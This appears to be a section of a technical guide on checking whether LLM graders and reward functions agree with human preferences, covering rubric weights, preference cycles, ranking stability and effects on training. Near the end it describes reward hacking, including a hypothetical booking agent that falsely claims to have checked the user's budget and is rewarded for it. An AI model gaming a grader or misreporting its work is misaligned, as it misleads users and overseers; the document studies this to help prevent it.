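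Halo is hard to measure. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared 12 language models with trained people who scored several traits of the same essays. The models showed more halo than one group of people and about as much as another. But the estimates for the same people ranged from 0.00 to 0.26 under one statistical calibration and from 0.36 to 0.59 under another, so the paper warns against comparing halo figures between studies.

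A simpler check looks at the pairs where people's preference on a criterion differs from their overall preference. In the example, people preferred run A overall but run B on respect for limits. A grader that used its overall preference for every criterion would get all such pairs wrong, however well it did on the rest.

Agreement on a single criterion is often measured on few pairs, because many pairs of runs tie on it. If three quarters of 200 pairs tie, only 50 are left, and an agreement rate of 75% has a margin of error of about ±12 points.

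### When people and graders use different weights

Two judges can also agree on the criteria and still choose different winners, the reverse of the opening example. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 21 language models compare 50,013 pairs of chat answers, both overall and on 87 attributes such as clarity and detail. When two models chose different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. For one pair of home-workout plans, 19 models split 8 to 11 on which was better. All 19 found the second plan more specific, and all 18 that answered consistently found the first more insightful.

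People showed the same pattern, with seven raters agreeing with one another on 62.1% of overall choices and 92.3% of attribute comparisons. This is weak evidence about how common the pattern is, because the researchers hand-picked the 23 cases, choosing 21 of them because models disagreed about them.

The 85.9% for the models also needs some caution, because it leaves out two models with severe position bias and every comparison where a model changed its answer when the order was swapped. It also averages over many attributes that hardly affect the outcome. When models disagreed about the winner, they agreed on only 64.2% of comparisons of factual accuracy and 66.0% of comparisons of whether the final answer was correct, so different weights explain only part of the disagreement.

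If the weights are the problem, a developer can change them without changing the grader. Cao and colleagues kept each model's attribute judgements and fitted new weights to preferences from the dataset they wanted to match. On pairs not used for fitting, average agreement rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, and all 21 models improved. The average gain fell to 4.0 points without one dataset that had obvious differences in style. For four models, the researchers also fitted the weights to only 256 labelled pairs per dataset, which raised agreement by 1.7 to 4.1 points.

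Changing the weights doesn't correct wrong criterion scores. In the opening example, a developer could find weights that make the grader's totals match people's choices on past pairs, but the grader would still be wrong about which run respected the user's limits.

Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, used fitted weights to find where graders and software developers differ. Their method, TRACE, covers three kinds of coding help: completions of a line or block of code, chat answers, and requested edits. For each kind, they had 13 automated graders choose between the two outputs in about 500 pairs where a developer had already chosen one.

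TRACE first uses language models to turn differences between the outputs, together with comments from three engineers, into a list of rubric items. Another model, GPT-5.1, then marks which output in each pair does better on each item, or records a tie. Finally, a logistic regression estimates how much each item affects the developers' choices, and a separate regression does the same for each judge. If an item's weight is larger for a judge than for the developers, the judge overvalues that item.

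Judges and developers weighted eight items significantly differently. In chat, the judges rewarded longer explanations of the code, while developers preferred shorter ones and cared more about details specific to their problem. For code completions and edits, the judges gave too little weight to explicit, clear code. One task was to count, for each day, how many days in a row a share's price had been no higher than on that day. One suggestion set the first day's answer explicitly, and the other computed it in the general loop. The developer chose the explicit version. Of the eight judges that answered consistently, five chose the other.

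Agreement was low overall. Even after the researchers dropped cases where swapping the order changed a judge's choice, the best judges matched developers on 68% of completions, 67% of chats and 56% of edits. The judges included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, which are now old, so newer models may have different biases.

TRACE used GPT-5.1's item scores for every judge, so it can't be used to distinguish a judge that missed a quality from one that detected it but gave it little weight. JudgeProfile can, because each model made its own attribute judgements. A developer who finds a difference in a criterion's weight using TRACE should therefore check the grader's own scores on that criterion before changing the weight.

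### Keeping two scores separate

Sometimes a developer wants to measure the trade-off between criteria. *Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses 4,335 tasks that each bring two values into conflict, such as loyalty and fairness, and measures which one the agent's actions favour. It derives this preference from two scores for the same run, so it compares values rather than runs.

Each task has a rubric with a set of items for each value. A language model scores every item 0, 1 or 2, and the score for a value is the weighted average of its items, rescaled to run from 0 to 10. Suppose loyalty has two items with weights of 2 and 1, and a run scores 2 on the first and 1 on the second. Its loyalty score is 10 × 5/6, or 8.3. If fairness has two items of equal weight and the run scores 1 and 0, its fairness score is 2.5. The loyalty score is 5.8 points higher. A gap of 0.5 or less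 counts as a near-tie.

Three psychologists scored 100 runs with the same rubrics, without seeing the model's scores. Their average scores and the model's scores matched on 92 runs, meaning that both favoured the same value or both were near-ties. In 80 of the 85 runs where the psychologists' scores favoured one value, the model's scores favoured the same one. Agreement was between 88% and 92% with other near-tie thresholds from 0 to 0.75.

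The model and the psychologists also gave the same score on 91.8% of the 1,080 individual rubric items. When they disagreed, the model most often gave full credit for something the psychologists considered only partly done.

Using the same rubric makes agreement easier and would hide any fault in the rubric. But Dong and colleagues also had people judge 300 runs as a whole, and those verdicts matched the rubric-based result 91.3% of the time. The conditions favoured agreement, because psychologists had checked every task and rubric to make sure the two values would lead to visibly different actions. Ordinary customer-service runs may not separate criteria so clearly.

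### Preferences that form a cycle

Even with perfect scores on every criterion, one overall score can't always reproduce people's preferences. Suppose people prefer whichever run wins on most criteria, and three runs have these ranks, where 3 is best:

| | Task completion | Respect for limits | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Run B | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Run C | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Run A beats B on completion and limits, B beats C on completion and efficiency, and C beats A on limits and efficiency. An overall score can match at most two of these three preferences, because matching all three would require putting A above B, B above C, and C above A. A plain average gives every run a 2, so all three pairs tie.

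Researchers who train models on human preferences face the same problem, because training often turns those preferences into a single score called a reward. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that a reward can capture a set of preferences if and only if the preferences contain no such cycle.

Cycles probably have little effect on preference agreement in most tests. Any single ranking must contradict at least one of the three preferences in a cycle of three runs, so if a share c of all groups of three runs form cycles, agreement over all pairs can't exceed 1 − c/3. If three criteria ranked three runs independently and at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings (5.6%) would form a cycle, which would limit agreement to about 98%. Cycles should be rarer still when criteria tend to favour the same runs. A developer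 who finds 75% agreement therefore needs another explanation for most of the disagreement, unless people compare runs in a way that produces far more cycles.

In *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, May (1954) argued from experiments and theory that people's preferences in many economic situations don't fit a single scale of utility, even approximately. Cycles can also appear when each person's preferences are consistent. If the three columns of the table were three people's rankings of the runs, majority votes would produce the same cycle. This is Condorcet's paradox, and *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) shows how it limits rewards trained on many people's pooled choices.

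A similar explanation may apply to language models. When a model makes many pairwise choices, those choices sometimes contain cycles. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) explains the cycles as the result of mixing several orderings, each of which is internally consistent.

To find a cycle, a developer needs preferences on all three pairs from a group of three runs. Collecting one pair from each of many tasks can't reveal cycles, though it is a good way to estimate agreement. Having the same people judge all three pairs on a few dozen tasks would show whether cycles are common, and the individual votes would show whether any one person's preferences form a cycle or only the majority's do.

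### Criteria that people won't trade off

People may refuse to trade some criteria for others. A developer might decide that no gain in speed makes up for an agent deleting a customer's records without permission, and that speed should matter only when two runs are equally safe.

A single score can represent a rule that puts safety first if safety is a yes/no criterion. For example, if safety is worth 0.6 and speed at most 0.4, the slowest safe run scores 0.6 and the fastest unsafe run scores 0.4. In general, safety has to weigh more than all the other criteria combined. Capping the score of every unsafe run can have the same effect.

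The rule is harder to represent when safety has many levels. With scores from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, safety needs more than ten times the weight of speed, or a large difference in speed will outweigh one step of safety. With a continuous scale, no weight is large enough, because speed can always outweigh a small enough difference in safety. A very large weight, like a gate, also increases the effect of the grader's errors on that criterion. A few clearly defined levels of safety that the grader can reliably tell apart are therefore better.

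Preference agreement counts every pair equally, so a grader can score well while failing on a criterion such as safety if breaches are rare. Suppose 10 of 200 pairs contain a safety breach, always by the faster run. A grader that ignores safety but judges everything else perfectly gets 190 pairs right, or 95%.

Reporting the breach pairs separately, as 0 out of 10, makes the failure obvious. But ten pairs are too few to show that a better grader is reliable, because even 10 out of 10 is compatible with a true agreement rate of about 70%. A developer with a criterion like this should collect more pairs that test it and report them separately.

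### Lawyers' rubric scores and their preferences

People's preferences may also depend on things that aren't in the rubric. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 51 lawyers and 30 legal tasks, such as summarising a credit agreement or preparing arguments against a court filing. The drafts were documents, not agent runs, but the rubrics worked in much the same way, with points for specific content and deductions for faults.

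Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the drafts at three levels of quality. Its instructions set six qualities, including analytical depth, precision and nuance, to "excellent", "good" or "intermediate". For each task, a lawyer received one draft from each level and either scored all three with a rubric written by legal experts or compared them in pairs, but never did both on the same task. The lawyers gave 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 preferences.

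| | Rubric scores | Direct comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in the intended order (win rate) | 0.542 | 0.669 |
| Spearman correlation with the intended order, by task | 0.150 | 0.908 |
| Median time per judgement | 4.7 minutes | 1.9 minutes |

The win rate is preference agreement with the intended order, with half credit for ties. The difference in correlation looks much larger than the difference in win rate because the researchers combined all the lawyers' judgements on a task before calculating the correlation. On average, 17 lawyers compared each pair of levels on a task. If each is right 67% of the time and they make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 93% of the time. Combining judgements helps much less when each one is right only 54% of the time. So the correlation of 0.908 doesn't mean that a single lawyer could reliably pick the better draft.

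One explanation is that the rubrics missed qualities that lawyers recognise when they read a draft as a whole, such as persuasiveness or strategic judgement. When the researchers compared drafts from different levels on individual rubric items, about three quarters of the comparisons were ties. The better draft scored higher in 13% to 14% and lower in 11% to 12%. People may also find it easier to compare two drafts than to score each one.

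The other explanation is that the lawyers preferred longer drafts and that these rubrics were weak. In 99.3% of comparisons, the draft meant to be better was also the longer one. Yang and colleagues therefore invited lawyers back to judge 300 pairs again, with the same excellent draft but a new version of the weaker draft that was longer than the excellent one. The excellent draft's win rate on these pairs fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

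To estimate the role of length, the researchers assumed that being longer had helped the excellent draft as much as being shorter now hurt it. If L is the effect of length and Q is the effect of everything else, then

0.703 = 0.5 + Q + L

0.437 = 0.5 + Q − L

which gives L = 0.133 and Q = 0.070. Length therefore accounts for 13.3 of the original 20.3 points above chance, or about 66%. The 95% interval is wide, from roughly 44% to 94%.

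This doesn't prove that the lawyers were biased towards length. A longer draft may contain more useful analysis, and rewriting the weaker draft to be longer may have improved it. The original comparisons also show no sign that larger differences in length produced stronger preferences. But if length made no difference, the estimated win rate would be 57%, not far above the 54% from rubric scores. The two figures come from different sets of pairs, and length may have affected the rubric scores too, so the advantage of direct comparison could be larger or smaller than these figures suggest.

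The rubrics, or the way they combined points, also seem to have been part of the problem. In five rubrics the researchers checked, 80% of the items matched one of the six intended qualities, but most of those concerned completeness. When GPT-5.4 used the rubrics, better drafts earned more points but also lost more to deductions. Its average scores put two levels in the intended order 37% of the time with deductions and 71% without them, the same as for its direct comparisons. Removing deductions made little difference to the lawyers' scores, so deductions can't explain the lawyers' results.

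All eight language models tested as graders matched the intended order more often in direct comparisons than with rubrics. Claude Opus 4.8 had a win rate of 0.890 in comparisons and 0.465 with rubrics, while the lawyers had a win rate of 0.669 in comparisons. The better draft was nearly always longer, so Opus may have recognised quality more reliably than the lawyers, or it may have preferred length more consistently.

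The main test also involved no trade-offs, since all six qualities rose or fell together. The researchers did test drafts that were strong on some qualities and weak on others, but only with GPT-5.4 as the grader. Direct comparison again scored higher, at 0.58 to 0.45.

Rubric scores sometimes match preferences more closely than this. In *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026), business experts ranked six models' answers to 413 questions, scored them on five general qualities, and marked them against a checklist written for each question. An expert's ranking had a Kendall correlation of 0.77 with the order implied by the same expert's scores, and 0.67 with the order implied by the checklist. Ignoring ties, the ranking agreed with the scores on about 88% of pairs of answers and with the checklist on about 84%.

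These figures are probably higher partly because each expert used all three methods on the same answers and could make the results consistent, which the lawyers in JudgmentBench could not do. The checklist matched an expert's own ranking less closely than the general scores did, but different experts agreed more on the checklist (0.43) than on the rankings (0.34). A detailed checklist may therefore make judgements more consistent between people while leaving out some of what each person prefers.

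A developer can look for criteria missing from a rubric by collecting rubric scores and direct preferences from the same people, then reading the pairs where the two conflict. If people keep preferring runs for a good reason that the rubric ignores, the developer can add a criterion. If the preferred run is usually just longer, changing the grader to match those preferences would make it reward length.

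## Does agreement on pairs make a grader good for ranking systems and for training?

After testing a grader on pairs of runs, a developer may use it to choose the better of two runs, to rank whole agents, or to supply the reward from which an agent learns. Preference agreement tests the first use most directly. If a booking agent makes several attempts and the grader picks one to keep, a method known as best-of-N, only the order of the scores matters. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a grader that orders every pair correctly is always the best possible one for this method. Ranking and training also depend on things that preference agreement does not measure.

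### Random errors average out, but biases don't

Suppose people compare agents A and B on 400 tasks. A's run is better by 1 point on 240 tasks and B's is better by 1 point on the other 160, so A leads by 0.2 points on average. Two graders score the same runs.

Grader X makes large random errors. The error in its score gap has a standard deviation of 2 points, so it scores the better run higher on only about 69% of tasks. But over 400 tasks, the standard deviation of the error in its average gap falls to 2/√400, or 0.1 points, and it ranks A first about 98% of the time.

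Grader Y makes no random errors, but it gives every run by B an extra half point because B writes longer messages. It scores A 0.5 points higher on 240 tasks and B 1.5 points higher on 160. All its preferences are right, so its preference agreement is 100%, but its average score is 0.3 points higher for B than for A. Adding more tasks would only make the developer more confident in the wrong ranking.

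Counting wins instead of averaging scores would fix this, since A still wins 60% of the tasks. But if the bias were 1.5 points instead of 0.5, B would win every task and counting wins would fail too. A developer can find such a bias by having people score some runs by each agent, then checking whether the grader's average error differs between agents.

### Two judges, nearly the same ranking

In *RubricAtlas*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how much a ranking depends on the grader. They built rubrics from 3,079 Chinese financial research reports and had ten AI agents write reports on the same 98 tasks. Two language models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GPT-6 Luna, separately checked each report against yes/no items, such as whether it compared a company with named competitors. The score, from 0 to 100, measures a report's completeness but not its correctness.

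GPT-6 Luna scored the reports 8.0 points lower on average, but Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.87. The two judges agreed on the order of 42 of the 45 possible pairs of the ten agents. In the other three pairs, the agents' average scores were about a point apart or less. Tau's 95% interval was wide, from 0.56 to 0.96, partly because the agents in third to seventh place had almost the same average score.

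The judges disagreed on about one checklist item in seven, so the ranking was much more stable than the individual verdicts. This is to be expected if most of the disagreements affected all the agents about equally.

Two language models can share a bias, however, and their agreement with each other wouldn't reveal it. Both judges gave longer reports higher scores. Claude Opus 5.5 ranked first under both and stayed first after a statistical adjustment for length. But in comparisons between reports of similar length, its win rate was 52%, against 60% for GLM-5.3, which had ranked second.

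Longer reports may simply contain more of the required analysis. Wang and colleagues added irrelevant or repeated text to 30 reports and found no detectable increase in scores. With so few reports, they could rule out only effects larger than about 3 points, so they could have missed one as large as Claude's lead over GLM, which was 2.0 points under one judge and 1.0 under the other.

The human check covered only single items. The first author judged 300 of them, with extra weight given to items on which the models disagreed, and agreed with the two judges on 74% and 72% of them. Nobody ranked the agents by hand, so the tau of 0.87 is evidence that the ranking is repeatable, but it doesn't show that people would produce the same one.

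The choice of criteria may matter more than the choice of judge. When the researchers kept only the questions covered by the expert report behind each task, the new ranking's tau with the original was 0.60, compared with 0.81 when they kept the same number of questions at random. The judges also agreed less when the criteria were vaguer. Their rankings by ten general rules about flaws in arguments, such as overstated claims, had a tau of only 0.53.

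### Ranking agents by progress and speed

A ranking needs more tasks when many comparisons end in ties. In *Offline Preference-Based Trajectory Evaluation*, Fernando Diaz compared agents on five families of benchmarks and found that they tied on success rate in 74.9% of individual comparisons. Diaz proposes three alternative rules that compare how quickly two runs make progress. These rules reduce ties to about 35%.

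One of the rules, return-paired preference, divides the task into levels of progress and checks which run reached each level first. Suppose a booking task has four equal stages:

| Stage | Run A reaches it | Run B reaches it | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable flight found | Step 2 | Step 3 | +0.25 |
| Price shown to the user | Step 5 | Step 4 | −0.25 |
| User's approval received | Step 9 | Never | +0.25 |
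| Flight booked | Never | Never | 0 |

Each stage adds 0.25 to the score if A reached it first and subtracts 0.25 if B did. The total is +0.25, so A ranks higher under this rule. The two runs would tie on success rate, because neither booked a flight.

To rank more than two agents, Diaz converts each preference into a fraction of a win. A preference of +0.25 becomes (0.25 + 1)/2, or 0.625 of a win for A. A Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of estimating strength from head-to-head results, then gives each agent a rating.

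Diaz tested the rules on the worsened versions of an ideal agent mentioned earlier, made by adding increasing noise to its behaviour. Return-paired preference put 94.2% of the pairs in the right order, slightly more than the 91.8% for the path-length measure. The advantage was larger when Diaz counted only statistically reliable differences, at 63.2% against 48.1%. The rules also found no false differences between two sets of runs by the same model.

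These preferences come from a rule that favours runs that make more progress sooner, not from people. The test suits that rule because adding noise to an ideal agent tends to slow it down. In real use, the rule could favour the wrong run. For example, if the benchmark didn't record the user's approval as a stage, an agent that booked without asking would rank above one that stopped to ask. Diaz acknowledges that speed isn't always desirable, so a developer would still need to compare the rule's preferences with human ones.

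### Checking a reward before training

Training an agent is expensive, so it helps to find a bad reward function before training starts. A reward function is a formula that gives the agent points at each step. A run's return is the total of its points, usually with later points counting slightly less. Given two runs, the reward function implies a preference for the one with the higher return. Muslimani and colleagues introduced the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in 2025, which is the tau-b between these implied preferences and a person's preferences on the same pairs.

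The coefficient can also compare mixtures of runs, which represent agents whose behavior varies between attempts. Suppose a driving agent earns 10 points for arriving safely, 0 for staying parked and −50 for crashing. An agent that arrives safely 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 points, which ranks it above an agent that stays parked, although most people would prefer to stay parked.

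Adding an agent that always arrives and one that always crashes gives four options and six pairs. The reward reverses one pair, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. That looks fairly good even though the reversed pair is the one that matters most if the agent can't learn to arrive safely every time.

Designers often add bonus points to guide an agent towards its goal. In one common kind, called potential-based shaping, the bonuses over a run add up to an amount that depends only on the starting situation. Muslimani and colleagues prove, for tasks with no fixed end, that such bonuses never change the coefficient if both sides of every pair start under the same conditions. If the starting conditions differ, the bonuses can reverse a preference, which is another reason to compare runs of the same task.

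The researchers tested whether the coefficient helps people choose a reward. Eleven reinforcement learning practitioners worked with a small simulated world in which an agent must find food but can't eat while thirsty. Each participant saw 12 runs ranked by a supposed expert, then repeatedly chose between two reward functions. The right choice was the one that produced better agents after training. Participants chose correctly 65% of the time when they saw only the reward functions, 93% when they also saw the coefficients, and 95% when they saw a chart as well. They also reported a lower mental workload when they had the coefficient.

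The test favoured the coefficient because the expert's ranking came from the same task score that determined which agents were better. Real experts make mistakes and may leave out something important. The researchers also chose runs that showed varied behaviour, which they recommend because similar runs can hide a reward's faults.

A follow-up study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), used human preferences and a harder task. Eleven practitioners set eight weights in the reward for a simulated lunar lander. The preferences came from one of the researchers, who had watched 148 pairs of clips and chosen the better run in each. All participants could see the returns that their weights gave to the runs in each pair, and six also saw the coefficient.

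Agents trained on the final rewards landed on the target 63% of the time in the group with the coefficient and 20% of the time in the group without it. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.042), but the groups were tiny and results varied greatly within them. Participants with the coefficient still adjusted their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 times for the others.

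Muslimani and colleagues then used a computer to learn the weights by maximizing a smooth version of the coefficient. Agents trained on the learned rewards landed on the target 70% of the time, compared with 50% for the usual method of learning from preferences, though the difference could be due to chance. Agents trained on the simulator's standard reward landed on the target 100% of the time. A reward fitted closely to one person's 148 preferences can therefore still be worse for training agents than a carefully designed one.

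### How many preferences does the coefficient need?

In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) used the coefficient to filter reward functions for a racing game. A language model wrote ten reward functions at a time, and they trained agents on the five with the highest coefficients. A vision-language model then compared the trained agents using videos and driving data, and its preferences were added to the data for the next round.

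Ma and colleagues later checked whether the coefficient could predict which of two trained agents the vision-language model would prefer. Its predictions were well above chance only after about 100 preferences. The main experiment had collected at most 40, ten per round for up to four rounds, so they conclude that the filter probably contributed little to their results.

Even 100 preferences may be too few. The researchers calculated the coefficient on samples from a set of 400 preferences and tested its predictions on all 400, so the test included the preferences used to calculate it. Those preferences also came from a vision-language model, which agreed with people on 74% of pairs, while people agreed with one another on 79%. Predicting human preferences could therefore take more data. The number needed will also depend on how much the candidate rewards differ.

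### The case for preference agreement in training

Many training methods use a grader's scores only in comparison with one another. The agent attempts the same task several times, and the grader scores every attempt. Each attempt then gets an advantage:

advantage = (score − group's average score) / group's standard deviation

Training makes the behaviour in an attempt more likely if the attempt's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. A grader that scores every attempt three points too low would make a pass mark unreliable, but the error doesn't affect training because the advantages stay the same.

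*Mobile-R1* uses this argument to defend its grader. The grader gave the same score as people on only 70% of the runs checked, but the tau-b was 0.86, and the researchers argue that the order within a group mainly drives training. However, they checked 30 runs spread across all five score levels, whereas in training the grader compared four attempts by one agent at the same task. Those attempts are likely to be much more alike, so the 0.86 doesn't show how well the grader orders them.

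The training result is also weak evidence for the grader. The training stage that used its scores raised the share of test tasks completed without a mistake from 29.4% to 30.6%, or six more tasks out of 500.

### Why the gaps between scores still matter

Two graders can rank four attempts identically and still teach the agent different things:

| | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 | Attempt 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
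| Grader P's score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Advantage | −1.34 | −0.45 | +0.45 | +1.34 |
| Grader Q's score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| Advantage | −0.85 | −0.57 | −0.28 | +1.70 |

P's scores encourage the behaviour in attempt 3 and Q's discourage it, although preference agreement between the two graders is 100%.

Razin and colleagues prove more generally that if a grader gives nearly the same score to all the answers an agent is likely to produce, the agent learns very slowly, however accurately the grader ranks those answers. They tested this by training a small language model with several graders, using another automated grader's scores as the truth. One of the several was a copy of that other grader with its scores squeezed closer together in the same order, so it ranked every pair correctly. The model improved more slowly with this copy than with less accurate graders, which ranked 59% to 66% of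 pairs of the model's own answers correctly.

After one pass through the training data, the improvement correlated at 0.83 with the variance of the scores and at −0.28 with accuracy on the model's own answers. The researchers had included a grader designed to be accurate but to improve the model slowly, so the negative correlation is not a general rule. The average of accuracy and variance predicted the improvement best, at 0.94. Accuracy mattered more later in training, because gains from inaccurate graders levelled off sooner and could reverse.

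The training method in that experiment subtracts an average but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Dividing would cancel out a uniform compression of scores within a group, but it would also inflate trivial differences. With division, scores of 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51 produce the same advantages as scores of 0, 0, 0 and 1. If the extra 0.01 is noise in the grader, the agent learns from it as strongly as from a real success.

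When all the scores in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from that group. A grader with few score levels will often give equal scores to a whole group once the agent's attempts become similar. So a developer choosing a grader for training should check how often this happens, and how much the grader's scores change when it grades the same attempt twice.

### Equal accuracy, opposite results

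In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that two graders with almost the same preference agreement can have opposite effects in training. The graders, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, compared chat answers side by side, and their accuracies on three standard tests differed by at most 0.6 percentage points. The researchers used each grader to train the same smaller model. Rewards rose steadily in both cases, but on other benchmarks the model trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

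Lai and colleagues think this happened because RRM-32B often picked the right answer for the wrong reason. In their illustration, someone is upset about a failed presentation, and a grader correctly prefers the kinder of two replies but gives that reply's bulleted list as the reason. An agent trained on such judgements could learn to write lists instead of being kind. When another model compared explanations on one of the tests, RRM-32B's didn't match the reference in 59% of its correct choices, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B.

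This is consistent with the collapse, but it compares only two graders, which could differ in other ways. A model's written explanation may also not give the real reason for its choice. A more direct check for a pointwise grader is to change one superficial feature of a run, such as its formatting, and see whether the score changes.

A grader's effect on training depends on which mistakes it makes as well as how many. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that ordinary accuracy treats all wrong preferences as equally harmful, although some do little damage in training and others even help. Versions of accuracy that account for this harm usually predicted the trained model's performance better, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

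Better-chosen pairs may also make agreement a better predictor of how useful a grader will be. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether graders can follow individual users' preferences. Accuracy on it correlated more strongly with best-of-N and training results than accuracy on other benchmarks did. Preference agreement may therefore still be useful for choosing a reward, but a high figure on a general test doesn't reliably mean the grader will make a good one.

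### Behaviour that the validation pairs didn't contain

Training changes the runs that the grader has to judge. Suppose a booking agent falsely claims to have checked the user's budget in one run out of 1,000, and the grader gives full marks to any run containing that claim. A validation set of 200 separate pairs contains 400 runs, and there is about a 67% chance that none includes the false claim, in which case the grader could have excellent preference agreement despite this flaw.

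If training generates 50,000 runs, about 50 will include the claim at first. Those runs get high scores, so training makes the claim more common. Eventually most runs may contain it, and the original agreement figure would then no longer describe how well the grader judges the agent's work.

Razin and colleagues found that a grader's accuracy on pairs can depend on which models wrote the answers, even before training starts. A grader trained only on answers from other models ordered 76% of pairs of such answers correctly, but only 59% of pairs of answers from the model it would be used to train. Graders with this pattern worked poorly for training and tended to cause reward hacking, in which the score rises while the real quality falls.

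A developer should therefore measure preference agreement on the agent's own runs before training and repeat the test periodically with new runs and new human judgements. The new pairs should include some of the highest-scoring runs, because training will make runs like these more common. People should also compare the current agent with an earlier version on the same tasks. If the grader's scores keep rising but people no longer prefer the newer runs, more training against that grader will probably make the agent worse.
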